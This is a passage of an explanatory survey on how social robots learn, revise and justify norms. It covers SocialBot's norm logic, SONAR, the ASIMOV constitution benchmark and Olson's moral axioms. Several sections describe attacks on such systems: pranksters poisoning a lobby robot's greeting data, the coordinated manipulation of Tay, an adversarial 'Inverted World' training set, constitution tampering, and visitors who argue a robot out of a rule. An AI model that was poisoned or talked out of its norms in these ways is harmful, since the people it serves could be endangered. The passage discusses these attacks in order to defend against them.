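Regular users can also account for most of the data. In the lobby, twenty employees who each greet somebody twice a day produce 800 records in 20 working days, while 200 visitors who each come once produce 200. The staff would supply 80% of the records, even though the robot's job is to greet visitors. In an emergency, people who can stay at home disappear from the records. Hurtado and colleagues describe a similar gap in navigation data. If nobody in the training data has impaired mobility, a robot may misjudge where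 a slower walker is going and get in the way.

A small group can also distort the data on purpose. Suppose the lobby normally has ten greetings a day, nine of them handshakes, and some pranksters add 20 greetings without a handshake. The share of handshakes falls to 9 in 30, or 30%. The fast robot stops offering its hand after four days, and the slow one after 22. Two people could do this by walking in and greeting each other 20 times a day. Ayub and Wagner's system wouldn't require even that, because the first person to answer a question settled the norm with full certainty.

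Microsoft had this problem in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Tay soon posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack by some users. People could reach Tay from anywhere, but pranksters have to visit a lobby robot in person, though their influence can spread if the robot shares what it learns with other robots. Hurtado and colleagues add that bias is easier to measure in a robot's movements than in a chatbot's posts, because the robot can record its own distances and speeds.

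Developers can make such attacks harder by counting each person only once a day, but the robot then has to recognise people, which some visitors will not want. They can also let the robot gather evidence continuously but change its behaviour only after somebody has reviewed the update. If a bad update gets through, they can restore the previous version. But review takes time, and in an emergency the robot may do harm while its makers test the new model. A hospital manager who wanted all handshakes to stop that evening in March 2020 would have needed a rule she could change directly.

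## Revising explicit rules

If the hospital's robot stores its norms as entries, the manager can stop the handshakes within a minute. She changes the deontic force of the entry for shaking hands from, say, +0.5 to −1, and the planner reads the new value the next time it chooses a greeting. She needs no new examples, and she can read the entry to check what the robot will now try to do. When the outbreak ends, she can restore the old value.

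Rules are easy to add, but a new rule can contradict an old one. Suppose the robot already has the rule "take the arm of a patient who is about to fall", and the manager now writes "do not touch patients". When a patient stumbles, the robot cannot obey both. A norm base with 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs that might conflict (100 × 99 / 2). Most pairs never apply at the same moment, but somebody has to compare each new rule with all the existing ones to find the pairs that do.

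Malle and colleagues resolve conflicts between rules by weight, which works if every rule has a sensible weight. But people who change their minds in conversation don't supply weights. They forbid something, later allow it for one person, and expect the robot to work out what is now allowed.

### When a later statement overrides an earlier one

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, propose a logic for working this out. Their software turns each statement into a time-stamped norm frame with three parts: the context in which the norm applies, the behaviour it covers, and an evaluation of that behaviour as obligatory, optional or impermissible. For example, when a woman, Karli, says the system may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes, the context is that the listener is her husband, the behaviour is revealing one of her prescriptions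 to him, and the evaluation is "optional".

The system uses the norms only to check whether a plan is allowed, after it has picked the plan for some other reason, such as answering a question. It therefore treats both "you must share" and "you may share" as permissions, and neither makes it start sharing.

A permission covers an act unless a prohibition that applies in the same context defeats it. This can happen in two ways:

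- A later prohibition covers everything that the permission covers. It cancels the permission entirely.
- A prohibition covers the act in question but not everything that the permission covers. It makes an exception to the permission, whether it came earlier or later.

A narrow permission makes an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition. The table applies these rules to Karli's medical records. The first three statements are the paper's opening example, and the rest come from later examples that continue the same story.

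| Karli's latest statement | Prescriptions to her husband | Health conditions to her children | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Do not share my medical records." | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2. "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3. "You must share my health conditions with my children." | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
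| 4. "Do not share my medical records." | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 5. "You may share my medical records." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 6. "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

Statements 2 and 3 make exceptions to the general ban because they are newer and narrower. Statement 4 repeats statement 1, but because it comes after the permissions in statements 2 and 3, it cancels both. Statement 5 is newer than the ban and covers exactly the same behaviour, so it lifts the ban. Statement 6 is narrower than statement 5 and removes only her husband's access to her prescriptions.

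If Karli had made the last two statements in the opposite order, her husband would still be excluded. Two norms can also overlap without either containing the other. If Karli allows the system to share her records but tells it not to upset her husband, it may share them only when that would not upset him.

The logic therefore favours prohibitions. A general ban cancels earlier, narrower permissions, but a general permission does not cancel earlier, narrower bans. This is a cautious choice for medical records, but it can surprise people elsewhere. Suppose the hospital manager forbids handshakes during an outbreak and later tells the robot that it may greet people in any way. The handshake ban is narrower than the new permission, so it remains as an exception. To lift it, she would have to mention handshakes specifically.

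### What to assume when nobody has said anything

Before Karli's first statement, the system has no norm about her records and needs a default. For sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure, a default that forbids every act unless a permission covers it. For simple acts, such as walking or sitting, they recommend permissive closure, which permits every act unless a prohibition covers it.

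With the permissive default, the system could reveal Karli's prescriptions to anyone who asked, before she had thought to object. With the prohibitive default, a robot would stand still until someone had permitted each kind of movement. The planner that Malle and colleagues describe is permissive in effect, because it applies no penalty to an action without an entry. A hospital robot would need both defaults, so someone has to sort its actions into sensitive and ordinary ones. Communities disagree about whether a touch on the arm is sensitive.

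### SocialBot

Olson and colleagues tested the logic in SocialBot, a chat program that people use through Microsoft Teams. Users tell it what food, drink and academic topics they like and who may know this, and they ask it about one another. SocialBot uses the prohibitive default.

The team wrote 1,536 artificial dialogues to cover every combination of conflict, preference and question in this small domain. In one, Plato says he likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to tell Socrates his drink preferences, then says it may share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct response is to decline. The permission to tell anyone about juice overlaps with the ban on telling Socrates about any drink, and the ban takes precedence.

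SocialBot gave the correct response in all 1,536 dialogues. The team compared this with guessing at random among five responses, an easy standard to beat, and had labelled the correct responses themselves. The result shows that the program understood these sentences and applied the logic without error, but not that the logic matches what people mean. For example, Plato mentioned juice last, and he may well have intended it as an exception for Socrates too. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that inferring what people believe from what they say is an estimate.

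The experiment covered only one kind of action, sharing preferences. The program also needs background knowledge, such as the fact that juice is a drink, to tell whether one norm contains another. It follows one person's norms at a time. If Karli's husband had asked SocialBot to tell him about her prescriptions in an emergency, the logic would provide no way to weigh his wishes against hers.

### SONAR keeps norms in a robot's control loop

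A robot has to use its cameras and microphones to work out which norms apply while somebody is talking to it. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a control architecture that keeps the norms explicit while the robot does this. Several programs handle vision, speech and movement, and another collects their results every 0.2 seconds. A central program turns the results into beliefs, checks which norms apply, chooses goals and sends commands to the motors and the loudspeaker.

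SONAR has three kinds of rules. Interpretation rules give a social meaning to measurements, for example that a conversation at a small distance is probably personal. Qualification rules adjust how the robot acts, for example by lowering its voice in a personal conversation. Obligations and prohibitions specify a condition and an action or goal. One obligation, unlike Karli's "must", makes the robot act by having it greet anyone at a social distance whom it has not yet greeted.

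The first two kinds can use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. A distance of two metres might count as "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2. Designers can then write rules with ordinary words such as "near" and "quiet", which the software converts to numbers.

In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology talked with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each met two versions in random order, for up to ten minutes per version. One version used a language model alone, and the other used the same model together with SONAR's rules. The participants greeted the robot, put on a captain's hat so that it would treat them as a superior, told it a secret, showed interest in an object and said goodbye.

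| Task | Robot did what its rules required | Times it did so at the wrong moment |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 96% | 0 |
| Captain's hat | 100% | 11 |
| Secret | 72% | 9 |
| Interest in an object | 52% | 26 |
| Goodbye | 64% | 3 |

The average success rate was 77%. Accuracy, which also counts behaviour at the wrong moment as an error, averaged 63%.

When people can read a robot's rules, they can trace some of its errors to a rule and see how to change it. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad's robot sometimes began to salute and say "Sir" before anyone had put on a hat. They found that their rule only required a hat to be visible, and proposed requiring the person to be wearing it. However, they could not tell from the logs why the robot sometimes took so long to respond to a goodbye that the participant left the room.

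Participants rated the version with rules as more enjoyable and considerate, and its behaviour as more appropriate. The paper's abstract also reports higher trust, but the detailed results show no significant difference in trust. The version with rules also asked more questions and moved more expressively, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of its norms. It took an average of 1.87 seconds to respond, compared with 1.53 seconds for the other version.

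Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested revision in simulations, separately from these conversations, during which nobody revised a norm. In the simulations, the robot kept its rules but learned what the words in them meant. People in one simulated society considered about 0.92 metres a "medium" distance, and people in another considered it about 1 metre. After every 10 or 40 observations of a type of situation, the software moved its value for "medium" towards the average it had recorded. The researchers report that the robot learned adequate behaviour from a relatively small amount of data.

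This method can revise a norm by changing the numbers behind its words while leaving the wording the same. A manager will read "keep a medium distance" both before and after the robot has learned to stand closer, so to inspect the norm she also has to see the numbers. The method does not add rules or change obligations and prohibitions. Somebody still has to make those changes.

### Constitutions that a language model reads

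A robot constitution can be written in ordinary language. Developers place its text before every request to the model that chooses or checks the robot's actions, so anyone who can edit a document can revise it. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used models to write such rules and introduced a test called ASIMOV to compare the results.

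The researchers began with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested a way to make each scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

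A model invented both the problems and the rules, which produced far more rules than a constitution could use. The most successful way of combining the rules was to go through the list and add one only if the constitution did not already cover it and it raised no ethical conflict. Designers who survey a community instead select rules by how many people name them.

The team also used a language model to amend rules automatically. The model invents a situation in which following a rule would go wrong, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being. Read strictly, it would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the model added that the robot should minimise harm.

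To score a constitution, the team asked a model whether an instruction violated it, then compared the answer with human votes on whether the instruction was undesirable. The alignment rate is the share of answers that match the votes. The team also ran an adversarial version, telling the model to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution. Their headline figures average the alignment rates from the standard and adversarial versions.

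| Constitution | Ordinary mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended 10 times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Nine rules by the AI company Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Anthropic's nine rules, amended 10 times | 87.9% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
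| 32 generated rules, amended 5 times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best generated constitution beat the human-written ones, but most of its lead over having no constitution came from the adversarial mode. In ordinary mode, it scored only about four points higher than having no constitution. Even this small lead comes from an uneven comparison, because without a constitution the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable.

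Amendment usually helped, but it made Asimov's laws worse, so developers have to test each revision and can't assume that a longer, more qualified rule is better. The winning constitution was about 298,000 characters long, or roughly 50,000 words. A hospital manager could hardly check it for conflicts before a shift. A set of 32 rules based on science fiction scored 82.3% and was about 12,500 characters long, which a person could read in 15 minutes.

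The votes determine what counts as correct. Sermanet and colleagues say that desirability is subjective and that the voters should represent the people a robot will serve, but they did not collect votes from many regions and groups. As with Delphi's scores, an alignment rate of 84.3% therefore measures agreement with one particular group. The questions mostly concern injuries and hazards, and only a few of the generated rules, such as one about communicating politely, resemble the norms a receptionist needs.

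Later versions of ASIMOV have concentrated on physical safety. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which covers more kinds of injury and adds videos and tasks about physical limits, according to Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, reports second-hand that even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 violated at least 30% of the constraints when they had to consider a robot's limits, physics and images together. Developers have since replaced both models. *ARC* adds that a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

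### Reversing the rules of a household

If a robot in a Korean home serves the grandparents before the children, it may be following the family's rule or a custom it learned from text. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *LUDIUS* by reversing the rule.

LUDIUS is a simulated household in which a vision-language model controls a robot. In one part, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the robot is given the family's rules at the start. For 11 episodes, the researchers wrote a second version with the opposite rules, such as serving children first instead of elders, and changed the scoring to match. They tested seven models on each version separately.

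The seven models and 11 episodes make 77 pairs, but Kim and colleagues counted only the 57 in which the model had passed under the original rules. In 56 of these, it also passed under the reversed rules. For example, one original rule called for using both hands when giving something to an elder, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so. When the reversed rule called for a single hand, it used one. So when these models could do the task, they almost always followed the family's stated rule, even when it contradicted custom.

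The only failure was by Gemini 4 Argon, in an episode about serving rice-cake soup, where it searched its memory repeatedly until it reached its call limit. Kim and colleagues say this does not establish that the model preferred the original rule. They also caution that testing one family's customs, even with varied rules, can't show how models would behave in other households or cultures.

Each run of the test kept the same consistent set of rules throughout, so no model had to abandon a rule it had been following for days or choose between an old instruction in its memory and a new one. A robot in a real home would face both problems.

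A clearly written rule also doesn't guarantee success. The six newest commercial models each passed between 77% and 87% of the full set of 100 Seollal episodes. Household rules can be hard to apply because the robot still has to do its job. In another part of LUDIUS, the family allows no speakers after 10 p.m., and a resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m. The robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound. It fails if it refuses the request or plays the news aloud.

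### Who may change the rules, and who can undo a change

If anyone could change a rule by speaking to the robot, a visitor could cancel the hospital's ban on handshakes. SocialBot avoids this by storing each person's norms separately, so only Karli's statements govern Karli's information. The Nao robot in Delft relied on the speaker's rank instead, shutting down only if an administrator asked. A hospital could combine the two methods by letting patients decide who hears about their health and letting only the manager change the rules on touch. Neither method prevents an authorised person from adding a flawed rule. Preventing that would require moral axioms, which are principles that no user's statement can override.

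Sermanet and colleagues expect that, once people have reviewed the whole text, users will add and remove rules to suit the place where the robot works. One of their generated rules told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision. Most offices would delete it, but a clinic that requires a human supervisor might keep it.

They suggest detecting tampering with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters a character. The robot would regularly compare the hash of its constitution with that of the official version on a trusted server. But the clinic's legitimate edits would change the hash too, so each local version would have to be registered as official. The hash also can't show whether an approved change was wise.

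Undoing a change takes more than stating its opposite. Suppose Karli makes statement 4, the second general ban, by mistake. If she then says that the system may share her records, everyone can see all of them, although before the mistake only her husband and children could see any of them. To restore the earlier state, she would have to repeat both permissions, or somebody would have to remove the mistaken ban. Because the statements are time-stamped, an engineer could work out which norms held on any past date by leaving out everything said later.

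A useful record of a rule would therefore include its old and new wording, who changed it, when and why. For a constitution, the record also has to include the model used with it. On ASIMOV's questions about injuries, the same text of Asimov's three laws scored 87.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 92.0% with GPT-4 Turbo. A maker that had since replaced the model would therefore not get a robot's earlier behaviour back by restoring an earlier constitution.

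All of this depends on somebody still maintaining the robot. In December 2024 the American company Embodied, which made Moxie, a companion robot for children, announced that it was closing after a round of funding fell through. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so families stood to lose its main function. Embodied then offered an update that let owners connect Moxie to their own server using free software called OpenMoxie. Parents who did this took over the robot's upkeep from the company.

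A robot that stores its rules and runs its model locally could keep working after its maker shut down, but its norms would stay as they were at the last update unless the owner could edit them. If the robot also checked its constitution against the maker's server, it would have nothing to compare the text with once the server closed. A hospital using such a robot would need its own copy of the rules, the history of changes and the administrator's password before then.

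## Deciding which common norms deserve to be taught

A hospital that has a copy of its robot's rules and the administrator's password can change any entry in the norm base. It still needs grounds for deciding which norms to keep. A robot could learn each of these three norms without making a single error:

- In the first week of an epidemic, most visitors to a front desk still hold out a hand.
- A company asks its staff what voice a robot that gives orders should have, and most of them choose a male one.
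- In a clinic's waiting room, white patients sit on one side and Black patients on the other. Everybody expects this, and a robot shows new arrivals to their seats.

A robot may correctly learn a norm that it should not follow. To decide which norms to teach, its makers could accept whatever is common, test each norm against fixed moral principles, look for the reason behind it, or find out whether people privately want it.

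### The case for copying common norms

Norms let people predict one another's behavior. At a meeting, everyone can assume that a colleague will ignore a ringing phone, so the discussion carries on. Sarathy and colleagues want robots to follow norms partly to increase coordination, predictability and safety. People can work alongside a robot that behaves as a person in its place would, even if they know nothing about its software.

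Breaking norms also hurts people. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, describe a hospital patient who tells a companion robot about a life-altering diagnosis and gets a cheerful reply. The robot has distressed the patient at a very bad moment, even though it has done nothing physically dangerous.

Designers also have no better authority to appeal to than a community's own norms. An engineer has no mandate to decide how strangers in another country should greet each other, whereas a community's norms at least belong to the people who will live with the robot. In 2019, Malle and colleagues made the stronger argument that no human community can exist without norms, so robots that enter one must conform to them. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Matthias Scheutz, one of Malle's co-authors, argues that engineers should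 speak of "norm alignment" instead of "value alignment", their term for making a machine's behaviour consistent with human values.

These premises support copying harmless norms better than copying norms in general. Seating in the segregated waiting room is perfectly predictable. A robot that ignored the seating pattern would upset the patients who like it, and a robot that enforced it would humiliate others, so the clinic has to decide whose distress matters. A designer who copies the majority also uses authority, by deciding that the majority should prevail.

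A robot that copied whatever was common would go wrong in all three cases. It would learn to stop holding out its hand once visitors did, though it might have spread some infections by then. It would have no reason to correct the other two errors, because the staff would still prefer a male voice and the patients would still sit separately.

### Why a common norm may lack support

The philosophers Coggins and Steinert argue that following a norm means doing what others expect, which may be good, bad or neither. They think research on norm-compliant robots generally makes the mistake of treating norms as ethically sound behaviour. Three of the seven troubles they describe explain how a norm can be common without being justified.

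Letting users choose the norms themselves avoids the paternalism of an expert panel, but it exposes minorities to what Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about American democracy in 1835, described as the tyranny of the majority. If 51 of 100 users want a norm and 49 do not, almost half of the people who helped to program the robot will consider its behavior inappropriate.

Requiring a larger majority to change a norm can make matters worse. If a change needs 80 votes out of 100, 21 people can preserve a norm that the other 79 want to drop. Coggins and Steinert worry that such rules protect what John Stuart Mill called dead dogma, meaning beliefs that people accept because hardly anyone questions them. They suspect that the handshake is an example, since it spreads germs and obliges people who dislike physical contact to touch strangers. Other widely accepted norms did far more damage. White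 Americans generally endorsed racial segregation for much of the country's history, and until the early twentieth century people in nominally democratic countries typically thought women unfit for politics. An accurate survey of those majorities, conducted to teach a robot their norms, would have included both.

A norm can also look more popular than it is. The Oregon landlords who misjudged one another showed that pluralistic ignorance can arise over something as ordinary as renting a flat. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found it among college students. Many of their respondents thought they were unusual in disliking heavy drinking, although a significant number of their peers disliked it too. They drank mainly because they feared that abstaining would cut them off from friends who they wrongly assumed were committed to drinking.

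In the 1970s, Hubert O'Gorman found the same kind of error about race. White Americans tended to overestimate how many other white people supported strict racial segregation in neighbourhoods. Only a minority supported it, but people who opposed it kept quiet, and their silence helped it survive.

A robot's usual sources of information would miss people's private disagreement with a norm. Suppose 80 of 100 employees say in a survey that they support a norm, but 45 of them are saying what they think their colleagues want to hear, so only 35 support it. Watching the staff would not correct the figure, because the 45 also follow the norm and may even scold people who break it. The robot would record the norm as having high prevalence and strong deontic force, and both values would be accurate. On Bicchieri's account, the robot has learned a real norm, and its makers go wrong only if they take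 the entry as proof that people approve of it.

The third problem affects people who know their own values but don't act on them. The sociologist Allan Johnson compares an old norm to a familiar route through a city, a "path of least resistance" that people keep taking because finding another takes effort. Coggins and Steinert apply the idea to a company whose staff sincerely believe in treating male and female leaders alike, but still listen less carefully when women give instructions and complain about these women once they are out of earshot. Research suggests this happens because people expect leaders to be assertive and women to be deferential, so a woman who leads as a man would often gets worse evaluations.

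If a company asked its staff to design a robot, they might give it a male voice for issuing orders and a female voice for helping people, because people tend to hear male voices as more authoritative. An anonymous survey could reveal opinions that people hide, such as students' secret dislike of drinking, but it would not reveal this gender stereotyping, because the staff would honestly answer that they support equality.

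Coggins and Steinert expect some staff to find a robot with a female voice irritating without noticing that their irritation conflicts with their values. A robot that learned from sanctions would treat their complaints as evidence that it had broken a norm, and would learn to drop the behaviour that the staff, on reflection, wanted.

### Moral principles that testimony cannot overturn

Better surveys would not help if a majority sincerely wanted something cruel. A robot would then need some norms that do not depend on what people tell it. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) begins with two observations that seem to conflict. The first is that social norms change over time, so an agent has to rely on other people's testimony and feedback to stay current. Nobody could deduce from first principles, for example, that one should wear a business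 suit to a meeting. The second is that an agent should grasp the most basic moral norms, such as the one against harming people, without anyone confirming them.

A system that learns every norm from people can't treat the two kinds differently, so it will be ethical only if its data happen to be ethical. Olson's example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, makes the argument precise by borrowing an idea from the theory of knowledge. Gullible Joe believes whatever his friends tell him. As a joke, they tell him that the moon is made of cheese, and by a remarkable coincidence it is. Joe's belief is true, but he doesn't know that the moon is made of cheese, because he would have believed his friends just as readily if they had been wrong. Olson argues that a robot trained only on people's judgements is in Joe's position:

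1. Suppose the robot has learned that harming people is wrong, and that this is true.
2. Its trainers could easily have given the opposite answer. Developers might have recruited a group of trolls, or people who were tired or joking.
3. The robot would then have learned, by exactly the same method, that harming people is acceptable.
4. So the robot's true belief was a matter of luck, and it does not know that harming people is wrong.

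The first step assumes moral realism, the view that some moral norms are true whatever anyone believes, and Olson says so openly. Someone who rejects moral realism can still accept a weaker conclusion, that a robot is unsafe if a different group of trainers could have reversed its most important norms.

Joe could check his belief by examining the moon, but a robot's camera can't detect wrongness, so the robot can only support a norm with a more basic one. Olson thinks this chain has to end in moral axioms, a small set of very general norms that need no further support. He thinks training the robot on carefully chosen examples before releasing it would not be enough, because later examples could override them. A machine could easily process millions of hostile examples, which would take a person years or even lifetimes.

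The software applies an axiom by combining it with a fact:

harming people is forbidden + driving drunk harms people ⊢ driving drunk is forbidden

The symbol ⊢ means that the norm on the right follows from what is on the left. The robot accepts the conclusion even if everyone around it approves of drunk driving. If it can derive nothing from its axioms, it adopts the local norm. The conclusion can change with the facts. In a video game where a collision hurts nobody, the ban on drunk driving would no longer follow.

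*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) tested this on a task from research into children's moral development. Psychologists describe a transgression, such as hitting a brother or entering the wrong bathroom, and ask whether it would be all right if an authority allowed it. People tend to say that permission makes it all right to break a convention but not to do something morally wrong.

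Olson and Forbus collected 133 such descriptions, 109 of them unique, and reversed every judgement to create what they called the Inverted World, where everyone teaches that people should hit one another and talk back to their teachers. They trained two versions of a program on this testimony. One had no axioms. The other had five, of which four prohibited harming an agent, hindering freedom, treating others unfairly and blocking access to resources, and the fifth required helping others. To score well, a program had to reject the Inverted World's morals while adopting its harmless customs.

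| What the program had to do | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Reject testimony that contradicts a moral prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Reject testimony that contradicts the duty to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Adopt the local convention | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The program with axioms missed one convention because it found a link between talking back to a teacher and causing harm. Its weak result on helping comes from a deeper difference between banning harm and requiring help. A ban on harm covers every specific way of harming someone, including kicking a dog, but a duty to help does not require helping any particular person, since someone can fulfil it by helping somebody else. The program therefore had no grounds for rejecting the testimony that one should not help an injured person. This would be a serious failing in a care robot. Olson suggests adding specific duties,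 such as helping anyone who is unconscious, or having the program work out that a failure to help can cause harm.

The perfect score on prohibitions is less impressive than it looks, because where the original studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their axioms. They also added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. The experiment shows that the logic can block bad testimony when the program already has the relevant facts, but not that a robot could recognise harm in a busy ward.

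The approach handles the epidemic well. From the axiom against harm and the fact that handshakes are spreading a dangerous infection, the robot can conclude that it should not offer its hand, even though most visitors still offer theirs. But someone has to set the level of risk that counts as harm, because handshakes always spread some germs. And if the stored fact does not mention the epidemic, the robot will keep refusing to shake hands after the epidemic ends.

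A robot can use the axiom against unfairness to reject segregated seating only if it also stores as a fact that seating people by race is unfair. Defenders of segregation would have denied this, and could have accepted the axiom while claiming that separate seats of equal quality were fair. The person who decides what the robot stores as a fact is therefore making the moral decision.

The program would probably accept the male voice. No single order given in a male voice does obvious harm, and people notice the unfairness only when they consider how many such choices reinforce the idea that men should lead. Unless a designer has stored that connection, the program will treat the voice as a convention and adopt it.

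### Who chooses the axioms, and what they leave open

Olson himself raises the objection that people have to write the axioms, so the robot still relies on other people's judgment of what is right. The designers have only given their own judgment priority over that of everyone else the robot meets. In 2022 Olson compared this to the theory that an act is wrong because God forbids it, with the designers in the place of God.

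Olson replies that the axioms should be few and abstract, so that they depend less on the outlook of one society. In 2025 he added that the people who write them should work behind what John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, choosing principles as if they did not know what their own position in society would be. A designer who might turn out to be a Black patient would be unlikely to choose a principle that permitted segregated seating. Olson admits that he may have deflected the objection without refuting it.

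Another advantage of axioms is that people can inspect them. Olson's later version of the program had seven, after he added bans on lying and on breaking agreements. A hospital's patients could read and dispute seven sentences in a few minutes, but nobody could question the thousands of strangers whose judgements went into a trained model. This makes the designers' decisions easier to challenge, though it does not give them a right to decide.

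Reasonable people also disagree about what the axioms should be. Olson mentions several candidates without choosing among them, including Moral Foundations Theory, which proposes care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty as the principles underlying the moral beliefs of different cultures. Talking back to a teacher could be a moral offence under an axiom about authority but is only a breach of custom without one, so two robots with different but defensible axioms would treat the same pupil differently.

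People who share an axiom can disagree about how it applies. Olson and Forbus discuss a belief, which they attribute to Brahmans, that eating chicken after a funeral harms a soul in the afterlife. They would let a robot follow the ban as a convention but not as a moral norm. Someone who holds the belief may accept the same axiom against harm and think the robot has its facts wrong. Olson and Forbus reply that "some acts are wrong, full stop", and that a society's moral beliefs can be mistaken. Their reply is plausible for murder, but much less so for a dispute about the afterlife, which no robot can settle.

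Axioms can also conflict with good practice. A surgeon has to cut a patient to cure them, so the program could conclude that the same act is both required and forbidden. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal moral dilemmas, which people might resolve by comparing degrees of harm. Olson later suggested that the program might only supply reasons for and against an action and leave the decision to a person. This would work for planning an operation, but not for a robot that must immediately decide whether to grab a falling patient.

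Many conventions have no deeper reason behind them, and on these Olson agrees with those who would copy common norms. A robot choosing between a bow and a nod can only get it right by matching what people do. Some conventions acquire moral weight because people rely on them. Driving on the right is no better than driving on the left, but once everyone drives on the right, a driver who chooses the left endangers others. It is hard to recognise which norms are only conventions. The staff who chose the male voice, for example, probably thought they were expressing a harmless preference.

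### The reason behind a norm

An axiom can rule a norm out, but it gives little help in applying the norms that remain. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023) that a robot also has to grasp a norm's "spirit", the often unstated criteria for following it when circumstances change. A driver who keeps waiting at a broken red light has missed the point of the rule, as has a shopper who stays in the queue after the fire alarm goes off.

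A robot can cause trouble while following a rule if it doesn't account for the rule's purpose. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting for a traffic light stopped in the middle of a curb cut, the ramp that connects a pavement to the road, and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to get across. The robot was right to wait for the light, but part of the purpose of waiting is to avoid blocking people who have no other route. If the robot had stored that purpose, it would have had a reason to move.

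Arnold and Scheutz doubt that a robot can learn such reasons by watching people, because behaviour alone does not show why people act as they do. They imagine a distracted pedestrian in the path of a truck. A robot that has learned only from ordinary behaviour would have no reason to push the pedestrian to safety, because people normally don't push one another. Collecting people's ratings of more examples would help only gradually. Nobody knows whether a robot would need a hundred examples or many thousands to learn what "show her some respect" requires.

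They therefore want to combine learned patterns with explicit reasons that people can state and correct. If a shop manager tells a cleaning robot to use another aisle because this one is unsafe, the robot needs a concept of safety that it can connect to its cleaning rule. Arnold and Scheutz (2022) had already suggested in *Extended Norms* that neither learned preferences nor explicit norms might be enough in real encounters with robots. Their later argument relies on scenarios rather than a working system, so the combination is an unproven design goal.

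Explicit reasons are also useful after the robot has acted. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify its actions, even when two norms conflicted. An agent that has learned only which action to choose has no record of the conflict and can't give a genuine explanation. People seem to want such explanations. In *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) asked participants which replies they preferred to commands that a robot ought to refuse. The commands varied in how badly they broke a norm and how far they exceeded the robot's abilities. The results suggest that a robot should consistently mention the norm when it refuses.

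Of the three cases, the epidemic suits this approach best. People shake hands to make a visitor feel welcome. If the robot has stored this purpose, it can infer that a handshake that may infect the visitor no longer achieves it, but that a nod and a friendly word do. It can also return to the handshake after the epidemic without relearning it.

The male-voice norm is harder to judge because it has more than one possible reason. If the staff say they want clear instructions, any clear voice will do. If they say people obey a male voice more readily, they may be right, but a robot given a male voice for this reason will use people's prejudice to get its orders carried out.

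In the segregated waiting room, giving the robot the reason for the norm could make its behavior worse. If the norm's purpose is to mark one group as inferior, a robot that reasoned from that purpose could extend the norm to places nobody had mentioned, such as the queue for the water fountain. Arnold and Scheutz mention fairness, equality and dignity as standards that may limit how a norm applies. These standards would give the robot grounds to reject segregated seating, but it would then be relying on moral principles, much as Olson proposes, and not on the norm's purpose.

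If a robot considers people's reasons, they can also talk it into things it shouldn't do. Arnold and Scheutz cite a 1957 paper by Gresham Sykes and David Matza on how offenders excuse themselves, for example by claiming that nobody will get hurt or that they are serving a higher cause. In an epidemic, a visitor might tell the robot that a handshake is harmless because he feels well. Arnold and Scheutz would limit the reasons each robot can consider and make those limits clear to people. A shop robot, for example, would not debate medical protocols, even if a doctor in the shop had to think about them while helping a customer who had fainted.

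They also answer Coggins and Steinert directly, though they grant that the critique deserves a fuller response. People who want to change a norm have to rely on other norms to do it. For example, a campaign against segregated seating depends on the expectation that people will let one another speak. A robot with no norms in its software would still face people's expectations, and someone with bad intentions could misuse it just as easily. When a robot's makers write a norm down, people can at least find and criticise it. This is a good reason to make norms explicit, but the makers still have to decide which ones to write down.

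### Asking people what they endorse

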